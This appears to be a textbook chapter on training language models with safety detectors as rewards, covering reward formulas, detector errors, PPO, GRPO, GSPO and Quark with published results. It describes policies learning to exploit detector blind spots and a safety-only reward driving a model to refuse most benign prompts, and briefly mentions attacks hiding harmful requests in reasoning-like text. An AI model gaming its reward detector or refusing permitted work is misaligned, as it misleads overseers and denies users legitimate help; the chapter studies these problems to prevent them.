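A refusal is nearly always safe, so a reward for safety alone can teach a policy to refuse everything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, therefore added a second payment. They trained models that can look up rules in a safety document, which holds 107 rules in 21 categories, before deciding how to answer. Their reward is

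$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

Qwen3Guard supplies both the safety reward $R_s$ and the compliance reward $R_c$. Their values depend on whether the prompt is harmful or merely sensitive (about a risky subject but with an acceptable answer).

| Prompt | Response | $R_s$ | $R_c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 0 | none | 0 |
| Sensitive | Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
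| Sensitive | Refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitive | Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The other terms penalise misuse of the document. $P_r$ deducts 0.4 for each faulty lookup, so a safe answer with one faulty lookup earns 1.1. A separate language model checks whether the model invented rules that it never looked up, and if so, $P_h$ reduces the whole reward to zero. $P_f$ penalises malformed lookups and responses that lack the reasoning or the answer.

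As Wang and colleagues define these terms, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt gets a higher reward than a refusal. This does little damage if every prompt in the sensitive set has a safe answer. But if a harmful prompt is put in that set by mistake, the reward favours complying with it. The scheme therefore depends on correct prompt labels as well as on the detector. Wang and colleagues took the harmful prompts from Salad-Bench and the sensitive ones from OR-Bench.

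With the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the average share of safe responses on five tests rose from 65.7% before training to 98.9% after, while the average rate of needless refusals stayed at 6.0%. A version trained only to imitate example responses reached 96.0% safe responses but refused 16.3% of acceptable prompts. The reinforcement-learning stage also gave extra weight to whichever kind of response was rarer in a group, those with lookups or those without, so the results can't be attributed to the reward formula alone.

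### Testing the detector on the model's own texts

Any of these rewards inherits the detector's mistakes. Developers usually compare detectors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Qwen compared its guard models with others on several sets of labelled responses, including HarmBench and SafeRLHF, and on reasoning traces with answers that it had labelled by hand. The table gives some of the F1 scores in percent, including Qwen3Guard's in both strict and loose modes.

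| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 72.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 62.9 | 52.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 87.2 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 86.5 | 64.2 | 83.3 |

LlamaGuard3-8B scores well on HarmBench but poorly on SafeRLHF. Qwen attributes such swings partly to differences in where the datasets' creators drew the line between safe and unsafe. Its clearest evidence comes from two sets of prompts, Aegis and OpenAIModeration. Switching Qwen3Guard-8B from strict to loose mode changes only how it treats borderline cases, yet its score falls from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis and rises from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAIModeration.

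Policy explains less of the gap on responses. Switching to strict mode raises Qwen3Guard's score on SafeRLHF by about 6 points, but leaves it nearly 17 points below its score on HarmBench. Qwen itself found the disagreement over policy weaker for responses than for prompts. Some of the difference probably comes from texts that are harder to judge under any policy. (Qwen is also comparing its own product with its rivals.)

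A published F1 score is a poor guide to how a detector will perform as a reward, because the score depends on how common toxic text is in the test set. Suppose a detector flags 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 450 toxic texts and 25 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 92%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are toxic, the same detector flags 9 toxic texts and an average of 49.5 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 15% and its F1 score to 26%.

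With a reward of 0 for flagged texts and 1 for the rest, the average reward in the second case is 0.9415. If the policy replaced all its toxic texts with ordinary harmless ones, the detector would still flag 50 texts in 1,000, and the average would rise by 0.0085. If it kept the toxic texts but dropped the harmless wording that triggers the detector, the average would rise by 0.0495, nearly six times as much.

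False positives that fall at random only add noise. But detectors tend to err on particular kinds of text, such as sentences that name a minority group, and the policy then learns to avoid those. False positives also make up a larger share of flagged texts as training succeeds, because toxic texts become rarer while the false-positive rate stays the same. Choosing prompts that provoke toxic text helps keep that share down. Hugging Face trained only on prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, for the related reason that the model learns more from toxic output.

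A developer has to measure the detector's recall and false-positive rate on texts like those the policy writes. The developer can sample the policy's responses, have people label them under the intended content rules, and compare the labels with the detector's output. With 400 harmless responses, an estimated false-positive rate of 5% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Recall is harder to measure. If 1% of responses are toxic, a random sample of 400 contains only about four toxic ones, so the developer needs provocative prompts to collect more.

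*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) recommends this kind of check as a general rule for any signal used to guide training, including content classifiers. The evidence comes from a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. Penalising the robot's planner for uncertain predictions, a common stand-in for danger, raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Using a small network trained on past collisions to set the penalty instead lowered the rate to 14%. A test on labelled data would have exposed the bad signal in advance, because uncertainty gave the more dangerous of two situations the higher score only about 60% of the time, against 97% for the network. Extending this result to language models is an analogy, but the check takes little compute compared with a training run.

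### A different detector for evaluation

A policy trained on a detector's scores learns to write the toxic texts that the detector misses, and the detector misses them again if it also measures the result. Qwen trained policies with its own guard model but tested them with two other judges, WildGuard and the large general-purpose model Qwen3-235B.

The judges' ratings differed widely even for the starting model. WildGuard rated 64.7% of Qwen3-4B's direct answers to harmful prompts as safe, while Qwen3-235B rated only 47.5% of them as safe. Results are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge, and using two judges helps show how much of an improvement depends on the choice of judge.

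Models with different names are not necessarily independent. Qwen used a version of Qwen3-235B to label some of Qwen3Guard's training data, so the two may share mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. A policy that has learned to score well on Detoxify will probably score well on Perspective too, whether or not people would find its texts less toxic.

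Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to filter ThinkSafe's training texts and to count harmful responses afterwards. To check whether this made their results look better than they were, they repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter. On HarmBench, 9.6% of Qwen3-4B's responses were harmful with Llama Guard as the filter and 9.5% with WildGuard. This comparison is a weak test because Llama Guard had rejected only 0.35% of the model's responses to harmful prompts, so the two filters must have left almost the same training set.

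DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B is a better test because Llama Guard rejected 12.9% of its responses to harmful prompts. The share of harmful responses on HarmBench was 53.0% with Llama Guard as the filter and 54.8% with WildGuard. The overlap between filter and judge seems to have made little difference here. But filtering out an eighth of the texts exerts much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, which can search for whatever raises the score.

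Wang and colleagues took their reward from Qwen3Guard and also used it as the judge, at least in their tests of untrained models. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible, or pairing them with calibrated open-weight classifiers.

### Fixing the version

A detector must also stay the same from the first training step to the last evaluation. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without selectable version numbers or a full record of changes. The 49% drop in toxic prompts mentioned earlier comes from Pozzobon and colleagues' 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

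Such a lopsided change means the scale had shifted, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer marked the same degree of toxicity. If this happened during a training run, the reward for an unchanged policy would jump. If it happened between two evaluations, a developer could mistake the shift for an improvement in the model.

Other hosted services carry the same risk. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always points to the latest version. Downloading a guard model's weights solves only part of the problem, because the model's prompt contains the safety policy, and rewording the prompt can change the verdicts. The developer should store the weights with the prompt, the threshold, the treatment of borderline labels and any limit on text length.

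Perspective is no longer an option for new work. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, and it offers no help with migration. Once the service closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to rerun a training method that takes its reward from Perspective, or score a new model on the scale that much of the older research used.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed record, so that researchers can compare a replacement detector's scores with the old ones. The archive cannot supply a reward, because a policy generates new texts at every training step and the archive has no scores for them.

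## Reinforcement learning on the full-text score

Reinforcement learning runs the policy and the detector in a loop, so the detector always scores texts that the current policy has just written. One round has five steps:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more responses to each.
2. The detector scores every response, and the program turns its output into a reward.
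3. The program compares each reward with what the policy usually gets on that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
4. For every token, the program multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by the advantage. It averages the results over the batch and moves the weights a small step in that direction.
5. The program discards the responses and starts again with new prompts and the updated policy.

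The update in step 4 is the policy-gradient estimate derived earlier.

In *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each training step used 64 prompts with 16 responses each, so the guard model judged 1,024 responses of up to 8,192 tokens per step. A typical run on a model with 7 or 8 billion weights took about 150 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

Writing long responses is slow, so many programs make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, and a large step could ruin the model before new samples reveal the damage. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it:

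$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For a token with advantage $A_t$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

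### The KL penalty

A detector sees nothing toxic in a response that repeats one harmless word forever. To keep the text readable, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

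The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own texts, of the log-ratio between the policy's probability for a text and the reference model's. If the policy gives a text a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.005, the log-ratio is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty for this text is 0.28, which reduces a reward of 0.9 to 0.62. A text's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a program can also subtract the penalty token by token.

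The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. Define

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$. With this in place of $r$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

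The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $p_\theta = p^*$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the reference model finds two texts equally likely. If the first has a reward of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the odds of the first over the second become $e^{0.8/0.2} = e^4$, or about 55 to 1. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. A raw logit, such as Hugging Face's reward, can easily differ by 5 between two texts, and with the same $\beta$ the odds would be $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion to 1.

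With a yes-or-no reward, the probability of every accepted text grows by the same factor, so the accepted texts' relative probabilities don't change. If the reference model writes a toxic text one time in five, a $\beta$ of 0.2 reduces that to about one time in 600. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model's own distribution with the rejected texts removed. Lee and colleagues prove that this distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model of any distribution that contains only accepted texts. If the detector accepts a share $\alpha$ of the reference model's texts, the divergence is $-\ln \alpha$, which is 0.22 when it accepts 80% and 2.3 when it accepts 10%.

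A topic can become less common even when the sentences that score well keep their old proportions. In the earlier example, the four sentences were equally likely and only "Those people are animals" scored badly. At the optimum, the other three share nearly all the probability. Only one of them is about people, so mentions of people fall from a half to about a third. Without the penalty, they could fall further.

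The penalty also requires extra computation, because the program must run the reference model on every response. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. both left the penalty out of their 2026 runs. Without it, clipping, small update steps and the other parts of the reward have to keep the policy from drifting.

### Setting the advantage

PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, which learns from past responses to predict the final reward from a prefix. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in the prediction when the token joins the prefix:

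$$A_t = V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

After the last token, the actual reward replaces the prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 0.80 before the reply begins and 0.75 after "Your idea is", and the finished text "Your idea is vile" gets a reward of 0.05. The first three words together then have an advantage of −0.05, and "vile" has an advantage of −0.70. In practice, PPO programs blend these one-token changes with changes over longer stretches, because single predictions are noisy.

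A good value model can therefore attribute a low score to the token that caused it, even though it has learned only from full-text scores, but a poor one will pick the wrong tokens. The value model is also often as large as the policy, and the program has to store and train both.

The two group baselines described earlier need no value model. Leave-one-out methods such as RLOO use the mean reward of the other responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar r$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_r$:

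$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight responses, and the detector labels six safe (reward 1) and two unsafe (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each safe response gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each unsafe one gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The program assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. In an unsafe response, "the" and "and" receive the same −1.73 as the words that made it unsafe.

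The table gives the advantages for other splits.

| Safe responses out of 8 | RLOO, safe | RLOO, unsafe | GRPO, safe | GRPO, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.29 | −0.86 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

The two methods give the same update direction for each prompt but weight prompts differently. Measured by the total size of its eight advantages, a group with seven safe responses has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under RLOO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the balance between the reward and any KL penalty from prompt to prompt, so the optimum above no longer holds exactly.

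Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward, so even a tiny penalty can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues tried deducting as little as 0.1 when their model looked up a safety rule for a prompt that was merely sensitive. If all eight responses to such a prompt are safe and helpful, and six of them look up a rule, those six get a reward of 1.4 and the other two get 1.5. Their advantages are then −0.58 and +1.73, as large as the advantages that separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The model stopped looking up rules for these prompts altogether in fewer than 50 steps.

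When all the responses in a group get the same label, the policy learns nothing from that group. These uniform groups become more common as training succeeds. In groups of eight, fewer than 1% are uniform if each response has a 0.5 probability of being safe, but 66% are at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. With groups of 16, the last two figures fall to 44% and 85%. Qwen filtered out uniform groups only once, using the starting model's responses. Zhang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters during training and so adjusts as the policy changes.

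GRPO also gives more weight to tokens in shorter responses, because it averages the token terms within each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a 50-token refusal with an advantage of +0.58 gets ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token answer with the same advantage. Weighting all tokens in the batch equally avoids this, but long responses then dominate the update.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) sets the advantage just as GRPO does. It differs in the clipping, which it applies to the response as a whole, using the geometric mean of the token ratios:

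$$s_i = \left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If a three-token response has token ratios of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, GRPO may clip the first token and keep the others. GSPO computes a single ratio of 1.11, the geometric mean of the three, and keeps or clips all the tokens together. This suits a full-text score, since the reward also applies to the whole response. GSPO needs much narrower clipping limits, because averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps the ratio close to 1.

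### Early results on small models

In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) applied PPO to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, uses PPO's clipping with $\epsilon = 0.1$ but no value model. The baseline is instead the reward of a "greedy" continuation, which the policy generates for each prompt by choosing the most likely token at every step. A sampled continuation gets a positive advantage only if its reward is higher than the greedy one's.

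Faal and colleagues trained their detector, a version of BERT (a network similar to RoBERTa), on 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw. To stop it from treating mentions of minorities as toxic, they also trained it to recognise subtypes of toxicity and to identify the gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation a comment mentions. This raised its F1 score for toxicity from 76.6% to 89.4%.

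They tested the policy on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. On toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17, and the toxic probability from 0.70 to 0.04. The next best method, training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, reduced them to 0.49 and 0.45. On prompts that mention particular social groups, the toxic probability fell from 0.37–0.52 to 0.02–0.03.

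These scores came from Perspective, a separate detector. But Jigsaw built Perspective and also released the comments used to train the reward model, so the two detectors probably make some of the same mistakes. Faal and colleagues also did not train a second policy with the simpler detector, so we can't tell from their results whether the extra training on social groups made the policy any fairer.

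Their program adjusted the KL penalty during training, raising $\beta$ by up to 1% per update when the divergence was above a target of 18 and lowering it when the divergence was below. If the program measured the divergence over a whole continuation, as the reward formula suggests, this is a loose limit, because removing toxic texts would require a divergence of only 4.6 even if 99 continuations in 100 were toxic. For most groups, perplexity stayed close to GPT-2's or fell, but on prompts about religion it rose from 71 to 95.

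Even this loose penalty was essential. Without it, the policy wrote a few sensible words and then repeated a fragment such as "cour" or "prec" until the continuation ended.

Hugging Face used PPO on larger models. It used prompts of 10 to 15 tokens as a compromise, because longer prompts led to more toxic text. In the test, each model wrote 30 tokens after each of 400 toxic comments from another dataset.

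| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 0.163 | 0.115 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion weights | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 0.170 | 0.151 |

The standard deviation of the scores across texts was about 0.3, so each mean is uncertain by about 0.015. The drop of 0.019 for GPT-J could therefore be chance, but the drop for the middle model is about five times its margin of error.

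Hugging Face found that the larger models were harder to train and collapsed easily if the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was too high. To fit GPT-J on one chip, it froze some of the layers and shared them between the policy and the reference model, which also left fewer weights to train. It suggested larger batches and fewer shared layers as improvements. Lu and colleagues used PPO as the main reinforcement-learning baseline for Quark and found Quark slightly better at reducing toxicity.

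### Qwen3-4B and the rise in refusals

Unlike GPT-2, a chatbot can refuse a request. In October 2025, Qwen reported that a reward for safety alone favours refusals. It trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason first, using GSPO and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

The prompts came from WildJailbreak. Qwen trained only on the dataset's openly harmful requests and on harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. After removing uniform groups of eight, Qwen had 13,700 training samples left for the thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

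The first reward is the guard-only rule described earlier, 1 if both the reasoning and the answer are safe and 0 otherwise.

The second, which Qwen calls the hybrid reward, adds a helpfulness score $h(x,y)$ from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2. For a prompt $x$, reasoning $c$ and answer $y$, it is

$$r(x,c,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h(x,y)) & \text{if } c \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

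An unsafe response can never get more than −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can never get more than −5.

In a group of eight responses with three helpful safe answers, three refusals and two unsafe answers, the guard-only reward gives all six safe responses an advantage of +0.58, so refusing is as good as helping. Under the hybrid reward, if the helpful answers score 3, the refusals −5 and the unsafe answers −10, the advantages are +1.20, −0.34 and −1.29, so the policy also learns to avoid refusals. But if all six safe responses are refusals with the same scores, the advantages are +0.58 for refusals and −1.73 for unsafe answers, the same as under the guard-only reward. The hybrid reward therefore discourages refusing only when the policy sometimes produces a better safe answer.

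The test set held 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The remaining columns cover Arena-Hard (difficult general requests), AIME25 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (science questions). All figures are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
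|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
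| Thinking, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly every test prompt. Many of these refusals were appropriate, since nine in ten prompts were harmful. But if the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model answering directly must have refused about 135 of the 210 benign ones, even if it refused every harmful one.

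The model did not learn to refuse every request. It lost only a point or two on Arena-Hard and nothing on AIME25, while a model that refused everything would score close to zero on both. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts that resemble its training prompts. Those were all harmful, so it never lost reward by refusing a benign one.

The hybrid reward produced a more useful model, but its safety is less certain. In direct mode, WildGuard labeled 1.9% of its responses unsafe and Qwen3-235B labeled 13.5% unsafe, a sevenfold difference. The two judges' rates also differed for the starting model, but by a smaller ratio. Refusals are easy to classify, but a helpful answer to a harmful prompt has to stay close to the topic without giving dangerous details, and the judges may differ on which details count as dangerous. The policy may also have learned to write responses that Qwen3Guard and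 WildGuard rate as safe but Qwen3-235B does not.

Qwen concludes that the hybrid model keeps its general abilities. Its Arena-Hard scores rose, probably because the helpfulness score rewards the kind of answer that does well on that test. In thinking mode, however, its GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and its AIME25 score by 2.1. These drops may partly be noise, but they are a reason to test abilities that the reward does not measure.

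### Guard models as rewards in 2026

Adding benign prompts is another way to discourage refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 benign prompts, with Qwen3Guard as the detector. A safe response to either kind of prompt earned 1, except that refusing a benign prompt earned 0. In the tests, they used Llama Guard 3 to judge safety and GPT-4o to judge refusals. The table gives their results for plain DAPO, the baseline for their own method.

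| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe | 23.4 → 86.1 | 30.1 → 97.3 | 63.3 → 89.0 |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 48.1 → 70.5 | 48.8 → 87.8 | 56.0 → 82.8 |
| Fortress, safe | 49.6 → 66.4 | 48.0 → 74.2 | 48.9 → 62.7 |
| XSTest, benign prompts answered | 91.2 → 95.2 | 96.4 → 91.2 | 98.8 → 98.5 |
| MATH500, correct | 91.0 → 91.2 | 87.0 → 87.5 | 91.6 → 91.7 |

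Only the Llama-based model became noticeably more likely to refuse benign requests, and mathematical ability hardly changed, even though training used no KL penalty. The gains were smaller on Fortress, a set of prompts that experts wrote to defeat safeguards. Training also gave almost no protection against H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful request in text resembling the model's own harmless reasoning. The two DeepSeek models resisted 3% and 1% of these attacks after training, up from none. Zhang and colleagues improved on DAPO by adding a detector that judges the reasoning token by token.

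Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary GRPO with their reward for safety and compliance. With Qwen3-4B, 99.1% of responses to harmful prompts were safe, and the model refused 4.4% of acceptable prompts, close to the results of their own version. These results were again measured with Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the reward. The model's safety therefore did not depend on the extra weight that their version gives to the rarer behaviour in each group. The extra weight mainly helped with general reasoning, raising the average score from 76.5% to 79.1%.

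Both versions started from a model already trained to imitate good responses. When Wang and colleagues skipped that stage and the rule lookups, final safety scores were more than 10 points lower at all three model sizes they tested. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already writes sometimes, so a better starting model gives it more good responses to strengthen.

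The training time for reinforcement learning can be hard to justify for a small model. Lee and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, with the guard model's safety probability and the response's format as rewards. They averaged the rates of harmful responses on three tests and the rate of needless refusals on a fourth. GRPO reduced this average from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe, which trains once on responses the guard model accepted, reduced it to 29.7% in about three hours, including the time to write the responses. GRPO did better on reasoning, scoring 45.7% against ThinkSafe's 44.0%.

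While gathering its examples, ThinkSafe told the model which prompts were harmful and that it should refuse them. The GRPO policy had to find safe responses without that hint, so the comparison does not test the training methods alone.

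## Sorting texts by score and training on them

In reinforcement learning, the reward sets the size and direction of each update. A developer can instead use the detector only to sort or label texts, then train the model on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This method needs no value model or clipping, and the developer can reuse a text many times, whichever version of the policy wrote it.

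### Quark's training cycle

Quark, the method of Lu and colleagues, adds five reward tokens to the language model's vocabulary. Each one tells the model which band of scores a text belongs to. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a continuation for each prompt, with the top reward token in front of the prompt. (In the first round the policy is still the reference model, and it writes without a reward token.)
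2. The detector scores the continuations, and the program adds them to a pool that also holds all the earlier ones.
3. The program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into five bands of equal size.
4. The program draws texts equally from all five bands, puts the matching reward token in front of each prompt, and trains the policy to predict the continuation.

After training, the developer puts the top reward token in front of every prompt. The bands are relative to the current pool of texts, so a continuation with a toxicity of 0.08 might start in the top band and drop to a lower one as less toxic texts are added.

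For a text $y$ from band $k$, step 4 maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, k) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, k, y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the usual log-likelihood, with the reward token as part of the input. The second is a KL penalty that compares the policy with the reference model at every position, over the whole vocabulary. PPO implementations usually estimate their KL penalty from the probability of the sampled token alone, which is noisier. Quark's penalty also averages over the reference model's probabilities instead of the policy's, so backpropagation can differentiate it directly.

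At any given prefix, the best policy under this objective is a weighted average:

$$p_\theta(v) = \frac{q_k(v) + \beta\, p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{1+\beta}$$

Here $q_k(v)$ is the share of band-$k$ texts with that prefix that continue with token $v$. Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If the reference model writes a slur with probability 0.2 and the slur never occurs in the top band, its probability under the top reward token should fall to 0.05 × 0.2 / 1.05, or about 1%, because the penalty keeps it from reaching zero.

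### How a label for the whole text reaches single tokens

Quark gives every token in a text the same label, just as GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The model can still learn which tokens matter, because some tokens are more common in one band than in another. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Among the texts in the pool, the chance that a text belongs to band $k$ changes with each new token as follows:

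$$P(k \mid x, y_{\le t}) = P(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, k)}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose 20% of the texts that begin with a certain prefix end up in the top band. A particular token follows that prefix with probability 0.05 overall, but only 0.01 in top-band texts. If that token appears, the chance that the text ends up in the top band falls from 20% to 20% × 0.01/0.05 = 4%. A token that is as likely in top-band texts as it is overall leaves the chance at 20%.

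If the reward is 1 for the top band and 0 otherwise, $P(k \mid x, y_{\le t})$ is what a value model would predict, and its change from one token to the next is that token's advantage. Quark never computes these ratios, but a policy that has learned to predict the texts in each band has learned them implicitly.

As with the policy gradient, the effects of irrelevant tokens cancel out only over many texts, here because those tokens appear about equally often in every band. If 155 top-band texts share a prefix after which the model is equally likely to choose either of two harmless tokens, the observed share of each will typically differ from 50% by about 4 percentage points.

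The ratios measure association, so a harmless word can get part of the blame, as it does in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example where only "Those people are animals" scores badly, the chance of a good score starts at 75%. "People" is the first choice in half of all the sentences but only a third of the good ones, so choosing it lowers the chance to 50%. Choosing "tired" next raises the chance to 100%, while choosing "animals" instead lowers it to zero.

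Each round can only move the policy towards the best texts already in the pool. By the formula given earlier for accepted texts, the top fifth of a pool has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 5$, about 1.6, from the whole pool. Larger changes require new samples. Lu and colleagues measured an average maximum toxicity of 0.194 on validation prompts when they sampled from the current policy, and 0.291 when they took all the samples from the reference model.

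### The GPT-2 experiment

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each, and on short-story prompts, which were not used in training. The table also includes their own PPO run and an older baseline, GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, stories |
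|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.572 |
| Non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.442 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.234 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.193 |

Quark's lead over PPO is small, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training enough times to give error bars. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores.

Human raters saw less difference. Comparing pairs of continuations, they judged Quark's less toxic than PPO's in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. They favored Quark over PPO on toxicity only for the story prompts, by 15% to 8%, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline. Raters did find Quark's text more fluent than PPO's, by 28% to 18%, and more relevant to the prompt, by 22% to 14%. Against plain GPT-2, they judged Quark less toxic in only 21%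 of pairs and GPT-2 less toxic in 7%. A typical continuation of a harmless prompt is harmless anyway, while the automatic measure uses the most toxic of 25.

Training with Quark took about 100 hours on GPUs. The program sampled new continuations 16 times over 8,000 updates. If each round covered every prompt, as in the published algorithm, the detector scored about 1.4 million texts. Quark therefore needs almost as many samples as PPO, although it has fewer components.

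Quark ignores how far apart the scores are. If most of the pool is harmless, two texts with toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04 may fall into different bands, while a mild insult and a violent threat may both fall into the most toxic one. Using more bands lowered toxicity further, because a narrower least-toxic band has a lower average toxicity, but it also made the text slightly less fluent.

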